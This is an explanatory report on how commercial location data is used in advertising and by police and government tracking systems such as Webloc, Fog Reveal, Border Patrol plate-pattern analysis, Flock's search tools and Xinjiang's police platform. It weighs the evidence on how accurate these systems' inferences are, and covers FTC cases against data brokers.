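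Advertisers also use location data to check whether an advertisement worked. Gravy suggested that one retailer combine the data with its own customer records to find out which online shoppers visited its stores. Data on General Motors car journeys was allegedly used in a similar way to assess outdoor advertising. The advertising company GroundTruth has passed an industry audit of its location, place and visit data, according to AdExchanger's sponsored article *Advertisers And Publishers Are Demanding Greater Data Accountability*. *The State of Location Data in Ad Tech 2026*, by the location-data company Unacast, describes streaming television as a growing source of demand in the company's own market. InMarket also sold advertisements targeted by people's location at the time.

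### A coupon experiment in a shopping mall

The best evidence that movement patterns are worth money comes from a randomised experiment with 83,370 responses over 14 days in June 2014. Ghose, Li and Liu, in *Mobile Targeting Using Customer Trajectory Patterns*, tested whether a shopper's path through a mall could help choose that shopper's coupon. Their earlier conference paper, *Digitizing Offline Shopping Behavior Towards Mobile Marketing* (2015), places the mall in Asia. Google and Adobe, which sell advertising technology, funded the research.

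Shoppers who joined the mall's free Wi-Fi gave their age, gender, income range and types of credit card and phone. Wi-Fi access points stood about ten metres apart, so the system could locate a phone to within about two metres. The researchers divided shoppers at random into four groups. About 20,600 received no coupon, 20,286 received a coupon for a random shop, 20,986 one based on their current location, and 21,490 one based on their trajectory.

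To choose a trajectory coupon, the software compared the shopper's path with other people's on four features:

- when the visit began and ended, and on which day of the week
- how closely the two paths ran together, with less weight for crowded spots, since standing in a concourse with a hundred other people reveals little
- which shops each person visited, in what order and for how long
- how each person's speed changed along the way

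Each feature counted for a quarter of the similarity score. A clustering program then sorted the shoppers into ten groups with similar paths. A shopper received a coupon for the shop that similar shoppers visited most, or for the next shop on the list if she had already been there. The method is based on the assumption that she will like the shops that people who move like her have liked, and does not work out what she wants.

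The trajectory method sent more coupons for some of the mall's 252 shops than for others, so part of its success might have come from picking popular shops. The table shows the results after Ghose and colleagues resampled the other two coupon groups to match the trajectory group's mix of shops.

| | No coupon | Random shop | Current location | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redeemed the coupon | – | 14% | 21% | 31% |
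| Average spent in the advertised shop | – | $22 | $40 | $57 |
| Average spent in the whole mall | $85 | $82 | $170 | $193 |
| Average time in the mall | 47 min | 53 min | 66 min | 72 min |

Shoppers also redeemed trajectory coupons in less than half the time they took with location coupons. The redemption rate was ten percentage points higher than with coupons based on current location, and this comparison is the fairest measure of what the path data added. Even so, 69% of people did not use the coupon the software picked for them.

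The figures for the whole mall are harder to believe. A single coupon appears to have more than doubled what people spent there, with nearly half of the extra money going to shops other than the advertised one. An effect that large is reason for caution until the experiment is repeated elsewhere. The researchers also removed shoppers whose details on the Wi-Fi form and the purchase form disagreed. Only people who bought something filled in the purchase form, so the removals could have affected the four groups differently.

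Trajectory coupons worked less well at weekends. In a model of each shop's daily revenue, each one added about a fifth less than on weekdays, though still more than the other kinds of coupon. The abstract of *Mobile Targeting Using Customer Trajectory Patterns* reports that the benefit to the mall as a whole also shrank at weekends and among shoppers browsing across different kinds of product. The researchers' explanation is that a well-aimed coupon can reduce impulse buying, because someone who came to look around goes straight to one shop and passes fewer tempting goods.

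A 2014 trial in one mall cannot show how well brokered data works today. The mall had nearly continuous positions, a year of past movement and purchase records, and visitors who had mostly come to shop, while a data broker has scattered points of uneven accuracy from people who may be doing anything. The mall's prediction was also easier to check because an unwanted coupon went unused, whereas a broker may never find out that it wrongly labeled someone an expectant parent.

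### How often the categories are right

*How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) checked the accuracy of purchased audience categories against surveys in which people described themselves. It examined more than 90 categories from 19 data brokers. The brokers had built these from web browsing, using cookies, small files that let companies recognise a browser from one site to the next. Categories based on location could be more or less accurate.

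The table shows average precision, the share of people assigned to a category who belonged there, alongside the category's base rate in the population. A ratio of 1 between the two means the assignments were no better than choosing people at random.

| Category | Precision | Base rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 25–54, from brokers alone | 24.4% | 26.5% | 0.92 |
| Men aged 25–54, with ad-buying software | 59% | 26.5% | 2.23 |
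| Men | 42.3% | 50% | 0.85 |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% | 1.07 |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% | 1.43 |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% | 1.77 |
| Interested in sport | 87.4% | 67% | 1.30 |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% | 1.71 |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% | 1.30 |

Sport has the highest precision but only a modest ratio, because two in three people would qualify anyway. The 42.3% for men looks worse than random guessing, but the comparison is inexact because Neumann and colleagues took their base rates from the general population. If the survey panel contained more women than men, random guessing would also have scored below 50%. Precision for men ranged from 26% to 63% across brokers, so a buyer's choice of broker made a large difference.

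Shared devices probably explain some of the errors. In households without children, 51.4% of the people labelled as men were men, compared with 37.2% in households with children, where more people may use the same computer. A family car or a borrowed phone would cause the same problem for a category built from location data.

There is less recent evidence, and it is no more favorable to data brokers. In The Record's *'Junk inferences' by data brokers are a problem for consumers*, Neumann said that many brokers' profiles in 2024 were no better than those measured eight years before. In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann and Tucker found that brokers profile people more accurately if they are richer, better educated or own homes. Jordan Abbott, chief privacy officer of the large broker Acxiom, told The Record that the company's inferences are "informed guesses". Arielle Garcia, a former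 privacy chief at an advertising agency, had seen one person listed as both a likely Republican donor and a likely Democratic one. Garcia said this happens because a broker can earn more from a person who is in more categories.

Augustine Fou, an advertising-fraud researcher quoted in the same article, made an exception for location data, which he called "scarily accurate". Older figures from the location industry suggest the opposite. According to AdExchanger's *Fix Location Data Inaccuracy*, Foursquare reported that nearly 80% of the location data in its stream of bid requests was inaccurate, and Skyhook Wireless said the same of the location data for about 90% of advertising space. Both companies sold location technology, which gave them a reason to disparage competitors' data. But an analysis of auction data in AdExchanger's *Location Accuracy Ad Exchange Data Falls Short* also found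 that some app publishers reported nearly random positions, while others supplied positions accurate enough to show the outlines of Florida's cities. MarTech's *Accuracy of location data declining as more publishers offer it* describes similar variation between publishers.

Fou and the industry could both be right, because a dataset that is mostly wrong can still be accurate about one phone. Fou's examples include the priest outed through location data, visitors to reproductive health clinics, and secret military bases. In such cases somebody looked for a person or place and found it, and nobody counts the searches that fail. These examples show how much damage accurate data can do, but not how much of the data is accurate. Neither kind of evidence shows how many people in Gravy's "New Parents/Expecting" category were expecting a child.

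### What the FTC alleged

The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. X-Mode, InMarket, Gravy and its subsidiary Venntel, Mobilewalla and General Motors all settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The complaints are still good evidence of what the companies offered, especially where they quote catalogues and sales material, but not of whether the categories were accurate, because the FTC's case did not depend on their accuracy.

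The FTC alleges that X-Mode supplied a clinical research company with information about people around Columbus, Ohio, who had visited certain medical facilities and then a pharmacy or specialist infusion centre. Of the allegations against X-Mode, this one comes closest to inferring something from a path. The second stop strengthens the inference that someone is ill, because many people visit medical buildings without being ill, but fewer then go to a place that gives drugs by drip.

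According to the FTC, InMarket kept nearly 2,000 categories of people, including "parents of preschoolers", "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy". The main allegations concerned consent and the storage of location histories for up to five years. InMarket's shopping-list app, for instance, asked for users' locations so that it could remind them about their lists in a shop, but did not mention advertising profiles. The Record reported the company's reply that it shared the FTC's commitment to privacy and was expanding its existing protections for sensitive locations.

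Gravy also made custom categories. The FTC alleged that it drew boundaries around particular churches and gave a customer the advertising IDs of people who attended, with the dates of their visits, sorted by how often they came. It allegedly did the same for events about breast cancer. One of Gravy's suppliers had collected location data through a screen that began "Let's get you some cash" and offered shopping rewards but did not mention data brokers. The FTC also alleged that Gravy kept using location data after learning that people had not given informed consent, according to Biometric Update's *FTC cracks down on two data brokers*. The FTC finalized its order against Gravy and Venntel in January 2025 (FTC, 2025).

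The complaint against Mobilewalla alleges that it helped clients target pregnant women, Hispanic churchgoers and LGBTQIA+ people, according to a summary by the law firm Davis+Gilbert. CyberScoop says the company also produced a report in June 2020 on the racial backgrounds and home cities of people who protested after the killing of George Floyd. The report described the protesters as a group, but to produce it the company had to estimate where each phone's owner lived and probably each owner's race. In General Motors' case, the alleged inferences were about driving habits.

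Kochava, a data broker in Idaho, fought the FTC for nearly four years. WilmerHale's *Federal Court Unseals FTC Complaint Against Kochava Alleging Unfair Data Practices* (2023) lists the information the company allegedly held, including names, home addresses, ethnicity, income, political affiliation and an "Expecting Parents" category. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes other categories, such as "Health" and "Education", that contained places people had visited.

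In 2023 the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho dismissed the FTC's first complaint against Kochava because it described only what buyers of the data might do in theory, without showing that substantial injury was likely. The FTC then filed a longer complaint. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Kochava, Inc* (2024), the court found the new claim plausible and wrote that Kochava's practice "may violate" the law. The court was deciding only whether the allegations would amount to a violation if they were true, and it did not find that they were.

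Kochava disputed the facts throughout. Its chief executive, Charles Manning, argued that the FTC wanted to "make an example" of the company and would not clearly define sensitive location data. In May 2026 the two sides proposed a settlement, which Kochava said formalised its existing safeguards, according to AdExchanger's *The FTC Bars Kochava From Selling Sensitive Data Without Consent*. A month later, Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026) still described the settlement as proposed.

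FTC commissioners disagreed about how much of the trade in location data is harmful. Bedoya (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, treated collecting and disclosing precise location without consent as an injury in itself. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed that selling people's visits to churches, clinics and political events without their consent injures them, but objected to treating categories such as "Early Risers" the same way. Relevant advertisements can save people time and help small firms find customers. Holyoak also argued that an advertiser could use a category of women with breast cancer to promote either a proven treatment or a bogus one, and that the advertisement is at fault in the second case.

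Like an advertisement for a bogus treatment, a truthful advertisement can hurt someone, because the guess behind it is right. The Record cites a Connecticut report of a cremation service's advertisements reaching a resident who had just finished chemotherapy.

### Advertisements aimed at clinic visitors

The Massachusetts Attorney General took action against a company that used precise location data to classify people as "abortion-minded women" and sent them advertisements about alternatives to abortion. The FTC cited the case in its complaint against Kochava as an example of the harm location data can do, according to Arnold & Porter's *Idaho District Court Unseals FTC's Amended Complaint Against Kochava* (2023). In citing it, the FTC was not alleging that Kochava had sent such advertisements.

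Most audience categories describe a habit or a stage of life, but this one is supposed to identify women who are considering an abortion. Location alone cannot show that, since nurses, patients' friends and women with other appointments visit the same clinic. They receive the advertisement by mistake, and it may upset them. When the guess is correct, it intrudes on the woman's decision by letting someone with a view about it reach her while she is making it. More accurate targeting would reduce the mistakes but expose more women to this intrusion.

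AdExchanger's *Reflecting On The FTC’s Latest Settlements With Sellers Of Sensitive Location Data* reports that Mobilewalla allegedly had a category for women who had visited pregnancy centres. Such a label outlasts the visit, so a woman whose pregnancy has ended may keep seeing advertisements for baby products until the label expires or a company removes it.

### Why a poor guess can pay

A category is worth buying if it improves an advertiser's odds of reaching the right person by more than it raises the price. Neumann and colleagues estimated both effects. A thousand banner advertisements cost $1.67 without targeting and $4.20 with it, while a thousand video advertisements cost $11.98 without targeting and $18.90 with it. With targeting and buying software, 59% of the advertisements reached men aged 25 to 54, compared with 26.5% by chance.

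Dividing cost by precision gives the price of a thousand advertisements that reach the intended group. For banners, this is $6.30 without targeting and $7.12 with it, so using the category loses money. For video, it is about $45 without targeting and $32 with it, so the same category, with the same error rate, saves the advertiser more than a quarter. These are average prices from the 2010s, and contracts vary, but the same calculation applies at any price.

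An advertising category can be worth buying even if its precision is far below 59%. Suppose that 2% of phone owners are expecting a child, compared with 6% of the people in an "expectant parent" category. The category is wrong about 94% of its members, but it is three times as precise as random selection, which at those prices justifies the extra cost for both banner and video advertisements. A wasted video advertisement costs the advertiser about two cents and takes a few seconds of the viewer's time.

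If police had an equally precise list of suspects, they would have to investigate 94 innocent people to reach six guilty ones, even though the list would be three times better than chance. Each innocent person might face questioning, a search or a record of having been a suspect, and the police would bear little of that harm. An advertiser, by contrast, pays for its own wasted advertisements and can stop buying a category that does not sell anything.

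Justin Sherman, who studies data brokers, told The Record that insurers regularly buy personal data to help set prices, so a wrong inference could raise someone's premium. Acxiom's Abbott worried more about errors in health and financial decisions than in advertising. A label good enough for advertising prams can end up in those decisions because the data does not stay with advertisers. Gravy passed its location data to Venntel, which sold it to government contractors.

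## What documents show about police and government systems

Police forces and intelligence agencies seldom publish evidence of whether their systems for tracking phones and cars work. Outsiders learn about these systems mostly from contracts, sales documents, records requests, search logs, exposed code and former officials.

### What each kind of document can prove

A contract shows that an agency agreed to pay for something, but not that anyone used it. In January 2025 the city of Dallas approved $303,963 over three years for software from the developer of Webloc, a system for searching phone location data. Dallas police later said Webloc was "not widely used". The sheriff's office of Pinal County, Arizona, paid about $90,000 for Webloc and a companion program, and its spokesman quoted an analyst who had used it only a few times. Citizen Lab collected both examples.

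Sales proposals and training manuals show what a customer should be able to do with a system. They are weak evidence of how well it works, because the seller picks the screenshots and will naturally choose a phone with many recorded locations.

Records requests can produce invoices and internal reports, but often produce only a refusal. Citizen Lab sent 96 requests about Webloc to authorities in 14 European countries and six European Union bodies, and no agency confirmed using it. Of 44 British police forces, five said they held no relevant information and 39 would neither confirm nor deny holding any. Britain's Home Office would not confirm or deny having Webloc, but did confirm that it had no products from five rival vendors. Citizen Lab takes this as a sign that the Home Office has had access to Webloc. That suspicion is reasonable, but the police refusals are weaker evidence than their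 number suggests, because a national police unit had sent forces a standard response.

Code shows what engineers have built or started to build, and search logs show what officers looked for. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports that police used cameras made by the American company Flock Safety at least hundreds of times to look for people by description, such as "person on skateboard". The logs don't show whether the cameras found the right people.

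Former officials can describe practices that no released document covers, but they may misremember or know only their own office. Two former Border Patrol officials gave nearly opposite accounts of how well their agency's system worked.

Systems differ in whether a person or the software decides that a movement is suspicious. Some retrieve past locations. The user names a phone, a plate or a place, and the software returns the matching records. Others infer intent, at least crudely, by picking out people whose movements resemble those of someone with a particular purpose. A retrieval system can still lead police to the wrong person, but the officer makes the guess about purpose and can be asked to explain it.

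### Webloc's searches

The Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies introduced Webloc in 2020. Cobwebs merged with Penlink, an American surveillance company, in 2023, and Penlink now sells Webloc as an add-on to Tangles, a program for searching social media and other websites.

Citizen Lab found the best-known figure about Webloc, that it covers 500 million devices, in a February 2021 proposal from a Mexican reseller offering the system to El Salvador's National Civil Police. The figure counts devices recorded at least once in a month, so many may have left very few location points. Another common figure, three years of stored history, comes from a 2023 document about an American contract. Citizen Lab considers it almost certain that Webloc's data sources have changed since 2021 and could not assess its present coverage or accuracy.

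According to the reseller's proposal, an investigation can begin with an area on a map. Webloc lists the advertising IDs recorded there during a chosen period, and the user can then open any ID's location history. In one screenshot, the history of a phone in Abu Dhabi contains 81 GPS positions from five days and 110 positions that the system derived from nearby Wi-Fi networks.

A user can also draw two or more areas and ask which devices appeared in all of them. In the proposal's example, a search covering parts of Italy and Romania returned 1,433 location records, but only two devices had been in both countries. This works for the same reason that a few known points single out most people in a phone dataset.

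To find out whose phone it is, the user can view a heat map of where the phone usually is by day and by night. The reseller said it was safe to deduce a home address and workplace from this map, and also suggested sending officers to places linked to a suspect. Researchers have used similar methods to find homes in GPS data, with the same weaknesses. The method would confuse a night nurse's home with her hospital, and in a block of flats it would identify the building but not the flat.

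Webloc can also send an alert when a monitored phone appears in a new place or an unfamiliar phone enters a marked area. Another tool searches for links between devices that have visited the same places. All these functions either retrieve records or use them to infer who someone is and whom they know. Citizen Lab describes no function that scores a person's movements for criminal intent, which leaves that judgement to the analyst.

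### How police used Webloc

The fullest account of police use of Webloc is an internal report by police in Tucson, Arizona, which the Arizona Mirror obtained through a records request. The police were investigating a series of burglaries and thefts, including the theft of thousands of dollars' worth of cigarettes. They searched for advertising IDs that had been near the crimes and found an apartment that the phones kept returning to afterwards. The search also led them to a bar where the suspect worked and to his former girlfriend.

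This example shows how retrieval can help when there are several crime scenes, because few phones would have been near more than one. But the report is a user's account of a success, written to support a request for reimbursement, and it does not show how many searches led to the wrong phone or to none.

The same report shows how the uses of a system can spread. Tucson's police paid for the software with money from Arizona's Border Security Fund. They wrote that they had bought it for sex trafficking investigations and that it had "applications that span across the agency". They also used it to monitor protests when presidential and vice-presidential candidates visited. In 2025 they said their current contract did not include Webloc.

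The sheriff of Goliad County, Texas, gave a less complete example. He told the Texas Observer that his unit was looking for a driver suspected of carrying undocumented immigrants and had failed to identify the vehicle from its plate. Officers had a shop receipt, so an analyst used Webloc to search for phones that had been at both the shop and an immigration checkpoint, and found six. If the driver had one phone, the other five could have belonged to passengers or to other people who had visited both places. The sheriff did not say whether the search led to an arrest, and the incident report that the Observer obtained did not mention Webloc.

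Los Angeles police are among the few customers whose search counts are public. They queried the Cobwebs system 136 times in 2022 and 1,319 times in 2023, although these totals cover both Webloc and Tangles. Other American customers listed by Citizen Lab include the Texas Department of Public Safety, the district attorneys of Queens and the Bronx, and police in Durham and Baltimore County. The US Navy's intelligence office and an Army command bought licences in 2021 and 2022.

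Outside the United States, the national police of El Salvador used Webloc from January 2021 until at least January 2022. Citizen Lab and the journalist Szabolcs Panyi found that Hungarian domestic intelligence had used it since at least 2022, and that Hungary bought six more licences in March 2026. They had procurement documents and anonymous sources for these purchases, but no records of whom the agencies searched for.

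Defence lawyers may not know when police have used such a system. The Texas Observer contacted 80 public defender offices and a network of more than 60 immigration attorneys, and none could give an example of Tangles appearing in court records. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) concluded that either the software was a waste of money or the authorities were hiding it from the courts. Another possible explanation is that police use a location search to find a lead, then build the case with ordinary evidence and see no reason to mention the search.

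### What Penlink disputes

Citizen Lab sent Penlink a summary of its findings before publication. Penlink replied that the findings appeared to rely on inaccurate information or a misunderstanding, and that they included practices it had not engaged in since acquiring Cobwebs. Penlink also said that Citizen Lab had listed products that no longer existed and countries where Penlink did no business, but it did not name any of them.

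The most specific dispute is about what a Webloc record contains. The 2021 proposal includes a sample profile of a phone in Hungary, which lists the owner's gender and age band and describes him as a commuter interested in basketball and luxury goods. Penlink replied that Webloc contains only location data tied to device identifiers, without age, gender, parenthood or interests. Each description could be accurate for a different year. But a Penlink document apparently created in 2025 advertises "demographic insights", which suggests that customers can still learn more than where a device has been.

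Penlink also said that its suppliers obtain users' consent through SDKs and filter out sensitive locations, which it has elsewhere said include hospitals, schools and religious institutions. Citizen Lab could not verify this. If the filter works, a Webloc search would not show the office worker's phone on the hospital campus, but it would still show her home, her office and a gap at lunchtime.

The reply does not, however, dispute the basis of Webloc's main function, which is location data tied to a device identifier. An analyst needs only this data to search an area, follow a phone and estimate where its owner lives.

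### Fog Data Science and federal purchases

Local police were buying similar searches before most of them had heard of Webloc. In 2022 the Associated Press (AP) and EFF used public records to describe Fog Reveal, a product of the Virginia company Fog Data Science. An officer could search an area for advertising IDs or enter one ID and see where that phone had been. Fog claimed to have data on 250 million devices. Some departments paid less than $10,000 a year for the product. Fog said that its data contained no names and that it helped under-equipped departments with missing-person and trafficking cases. Like Webloc, Fog Reveal retrieved locations, and officers had to work out what they meant. AP found that court records rarely mentioned Fog Reveal.

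US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports people, began buying phone location data in 2019. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which is also part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ran a pilot to test whether advertising IDs were useful in border investigations. An internal privacy review of the pilot, summarised in Biometric Update's *DHS quietly built pathway to track Americans through advertising data economy*, describes a tool for examining past movements rather than tracking people live. Analysts could search several years of history in 90-day blocks and look for devices that had travelled together.

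In an audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2023), the internal watchdog of the Department of Homeland Security, found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had bought and used such data without the required privacy assessments. It also found that supervisors did not review the logs of who had searched for what, and that one employee had used the data to track coworkers. Employees also shared accounts and passwords, and a log cannot establish who made a search on a shared account.

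ICE stopped using the data in 2023, but two years later it signed a new contract, worth up to $2.3 million, for Tangles and Webloc licences from September 2025 to September 2026. According to the contract document, investigators would use them on cross-border crimes. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Tool to Monitor Phones in Entire Neighborhoods* describes material on how Webloc can detect phones in a city block and follow them from work to home. It also describes an internal analysis in which ICE concluded that no warrant was necessary.

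Seventy-two members of Congress asked the inspector general to investigate again. According to their letter, published by the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026), ICE cancelled a briefing on the contract the day before it was due, without explanation. The department had still not adopted the policy on commercial location data that the inspector general recommended in 2023. ICE officials had also defended earlier purchases by calling the data "anonymized", according to the letter. That description is hard to reconcile with Webloc's sales material, in which the reseller told analysts that identifying the person behind the device was vital.

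Homeland Security may next buy an AI-assisted system for searching communication records. *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search* (Wriston and Barragán, 2026) describes an October 2026 notice of a planned contract with Penlink, for one year with options for four more. The system would hold billions of records, including live wiretaps, phone locations and lists of every phone that connected to a particular mast. At least 500 agents would be able to use it at once and ask the AI assistant in plain English to summarise, map or chart the data.

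The notice does not mention Webloc, so it is unclear whether the new system will use its data. A request to summarise a phone's movements is not a request to judge its owner, but written summaries tend to supply reasons for the movements. A language model could easily write that someone "visited a clinic" when the record contains only coordinates near one. The system is required to log every use of the assistant, which would help to catch such errors if somebody reads the logs. Supervisors failed to do so with the earlier databases.

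### The Border Patrol's "patterns of life"

The Border Patrol, part of CBP, uses software to flag cars based on their origin, destination and route, not only to retrieve data. Tau and Burke (2025) reported on this programme for AP in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*. Their sources included eight former officials, thousands of pages of government and court documents, and more than 70 pages of group chats between federal agents and Texas deputies.

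CBP calls the system the Conveyance Monitoring and Predictive Recognition System. In a budget request for 2024, CBP told Congress that it matches plates against "hot lists" to help identify "travel patterns indicative of illegal border related activities". Unlike looking up a plate on a list of wanted cars, deciding that a pattern of travel indicates a crime is an inference, and it can cast suspicion on a driver who is on no list.

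Over time, plate readers build up a sparse record of each car's movements, which the agency calls its "pattern of life". An algorithm can flag an unusual pattern, and a person then inspects it. Agents may pass a tip to local police, who sometimes stop the car for a minor traffic offence without telling the driver about the tip.

Tau and Burke found that agents had treated drivers as suspicious for using backcountry roads, driving rental cars or making short trips to the border region. A former CBP official said the agency also assessed whether drivers were deliberately avoiding checkpoints. This reasoning resembles inverse planning. Avoiding the checkpoint would explain why a driver took a road that adds 20 minutes to every likely trip, but so would a queue at the checkpoint, a stop at a friend's ranch or bad directions from a phone. Two camera sightings an hour apart can't distinguish these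 explanations.

AP could not determine exactly how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route. A rule that flags anyone who returns from the border within six hours will select different people from one that flags anyone who returns within two days, and the looser rule may include a large share of ordinary visitors. The results also depend on whether "abnormal" means unusual for this driver or unusual among drivers in general. A courier who goes to the border every Thursday has a regular routine, but few other drivers share it.

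The evidence on accuracy consists of two recollections. A former agent who had worked on the programme in California said that it found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. An official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based only on plate patterns. Both accounts could be honest. If agents acted on a pattern only when they also had other information, they might have found contraband often without ever relying on the pattern alone. The 85% would then reflect the agent's judgement and the other information as well as the algorithm. The number of stops is also unknown, so the figure could be based on 20 cars or 2,000.

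The Border Patrol's network of plate readers is large and includes cameras run by others. The agency has access to readers run by the Drug Enforcement Administration and has received data from at least three private vendors. For a time, it could use at least 1,600 readers in 22 states through Flock alone. Flock told AP that it had paused its pilot programmes with CBP and another federal agency "for now". Local forces also buy readers with federal grants, and the Border Patrol connects them to its own system.

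A policy document about this programme did not describe practice accurately. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security wrote that CBP might hide cameras while it investigated an area or smuggling route, then remove them. In October 2025 an AP photographer visited the sites listed in more than two dozen camera permits in Arizona and found most of the hidden equipment still there. Some of it was inside the orange and yellow barrels that normally mark roadworks.

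Former officials told AP that the agency tried to keep the programme out of police reports and court documents, and proposed dropping charges rather than disclose details about its hidden readers. CBP's lawyers also told local governments in Arizona and Texas to withhold records from AP. CBP replied that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks under a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework", and that, for national security reasons, it does not discuss specific uses. Hiding camera locations from smugglers may be justified, but publishing how many flagged cars contained nothing illegal would do much less to help smugglers avoid the cameras.

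### Flock's pattern searches

Flock's cameras are in more than 6,000 American communities. The original product shows where and when the cameras recorded a particular plate. In 2025 Flock added alerts for movement patterns that might interest police, such as a car appearing in several states. The ACLU objected that this would direct suspicion at innocent people whose travel happens to match the patterns an algorithm flags. A car seen in several states could belong to a trafficker, but also to a lorry driver, a travelling nurse or a family on holiday.

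A newer tool, OS Investigate, lets officers ask for patterns themselves. WIRED's reporters Dhruv Mehrotra and Dell Cameron reconstructed it in August 2026 from files exposed through Flock's login pages. According to The Next Web's summary of their investigation, *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, the files contained ready-made prompts, search forms and planned workflows. Nineteen of the prompts WIRED examined focus on patterns, and 14 of these need no plate, name or physical description. The officer supplies a place, a period and a kind of behaviour, and the software returns matching vehicles or people.

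The table lists some of the searches The Next Web describes. The last column gives examples of ordinary people each search could also return.

| Search | What the software looks for | Who else could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Companions of a known car | vehicles seen near a given plate | commuters on the same road |
| Likely witnesses | vehicles most often seen in a neighbourhood in the past 14 days | residents, carers, delivery drivers |
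| Visits to several shops | vehicles at three or more shops in three days | anyone catching up on errands |
| Repeated arrests | people arrested more than twice in two years, with their homes mapped and a detailed "workup" on three of them | people whom no court convicted |

The search for witnesses shows that a pattern can be useful without implying guilt. Detectives have long knocked on doors near a crime, and a list of cars that are often in the street is a sensible way to decide whom to ask. The search for visits to several shops is presumably meant to find organised shoplifters, but it lists people on the basis of a weak sign, because many honest shoppers behave the same way.

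OS Investigate can also combine plate records with police case files, arrest records, emergency call logs and commercial identity databases. It can use a plate to find names, addresses, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts. Flock has long said that its cameras "cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals". Even if that is true of the cameras, a system that looks up a car's owner in another database can identify individuals.

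Chad Marlow of the ACLU worried about the wording of the prompts, which officers can edit. Asking whether the data contains any criminal patterns allows a "no" answer, while an instruction to find criminal patterns may lead the software to produce some. Language models often complete a task as worded, so this is a practical concern. The exposed files do not show whether Flock's software does this, because they did not include the model's underlying instructions or the checks that run on Flock's servers.

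Flock told WIRED that the tool was still in development with a small group of police partners, that it was separate from the licence plate product, and that its features might change before any wider release. It did not dispute the features WIRED described. Gizmodo's *Flock's New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates* also reports testing with a small group of agencies, but it draws on the WIRED investigation and so is not independent confirmation. The evidence supports the conclusion that Flock has built these searches and is testing them, but it does not show that any search has led to an arrest or to the questioning of an innocent person.

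On 13 August, shortly before WIRED's report, Flock announced new safeguards for its network. It cut the default time for keeping records to seven days, added automatic lockouts for unusual activity and said that by the end of 2026 officers would have to attach a case code to every search. One reason for such controls is misuse by individual officers. The Washington Post had reported that at least 50 law-enforcement officials had been accused of or charged with misusing plate-reader technology, some for allegedly stalking former partners, and that 46 of the cases involved Flock cameras.

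A required case code should make it harder for an officer to look up a former partner's car, although the officer could still enter a code from an unrelated case. It does less to limit pattern searches, because an officer investigating a real theft can enter a valid code and receive a list of 30 shoppers. Shorter retention may do more, because patterns take time to appear. The search for likely witnesses looks back 14 days, so with seven days of records it would have only half its data. But seven days is a default, and the search would lose no data at an agency that keeps records for at least 14 days.

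### The police platform in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, in north-western China, have used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines movement data with many other kinds of personal information. Human Rights Watch described it in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), after obtaining a copy of the phone app that officers used to communicate with the system. Researchers reverse engineered the app to see what information it prompted officers to collect and what it flagged for them to investigate.

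The platform traces people through their phones, vehicles and identity cards, and alerts police to behavior the authorities consider abnormal. People could be investigated for leaving their registered area of residence without police permission, using a phone registered to someone else, or using an unusual amount of electricity. Some of the rules were simple conditions. For example, if the driver of a car was not its registered owner, the police were to find out why.

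Such rules treat an irregularity as a possible sign of disloyalty or danger, without estimating where the driver is going. An officer then visits or questions the person. This makes the platform a clearer case of inferring intent than Webloc, even though its methods may be much cruder than researchers' goal-inference models. People everywhere borrow relatives' cars, so a rule that flags this will mostly flag ordinary sharing within families.

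The app's code could not show how often police acted on an alert, but a leaked police bulletin, published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in November 2019, gives some idea. According to the bulletin, the platform identified 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the detention camps, and criminally detained another 706. These numbers are not evidence that those people had planned any harm, because the authorities did not test the platform's suspicions before acting on them. China's government has described its measures in Xinjiang as a response to terrorism and extremism.

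The Border Patrol's algorithm and the Xinjiang platform both compare people's movements with what officials consider normal travel. The consequences differ enormously, and so does the ability of courts and journalists to challenge the systems. A driver in Texas can sue, and reporters can obtain group chats through a records request, whereas outsiders learned how the Xinjiang platform worked from a copy of its app and a leak.

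### Claims of benefit

Vendors and agencies defend these systems mainly with examples. Penlink says customers use its tools to find kidnapped children, combat human and drug trafficking and identify possible terrorist threats. *From missing children to homicide suspects* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Flock launched a searchable collection of more than 3,000 cases in which police used its technology to locate suspects, recover vehicles and find missing people.

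Many of these cases are credible. A plate reader is well suited to finding a stolen car, because the police know the plate and can check the match by looking at the car. They can recognise a missing person's vehicle just as easily, and finding even one missing child this way matters a great deal to the family.

But a collection of solved cases cannot show how often a system helps. Flock chose the cases, and such a collection would not normally include an investigation in which the cameras sent officers after the wrong car. The cases also don't show what would have happened without the cameras, since police recover stolen cars and find missing people by other means too. To estimate the benefit, someone would have to compare similar areas with and without the cameras, or follow every search from a given period to its outcome.

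Success at retrieval is poor evidence that a system can infer intentions. When police find a kidnapper's car by its plate, they show that the cameras can read plates. That is no evidence that a driver who visited three shops in three days is a thief. Vendors that sell both functions have a reason to present them as one product, so it helps to check which function solved each case.

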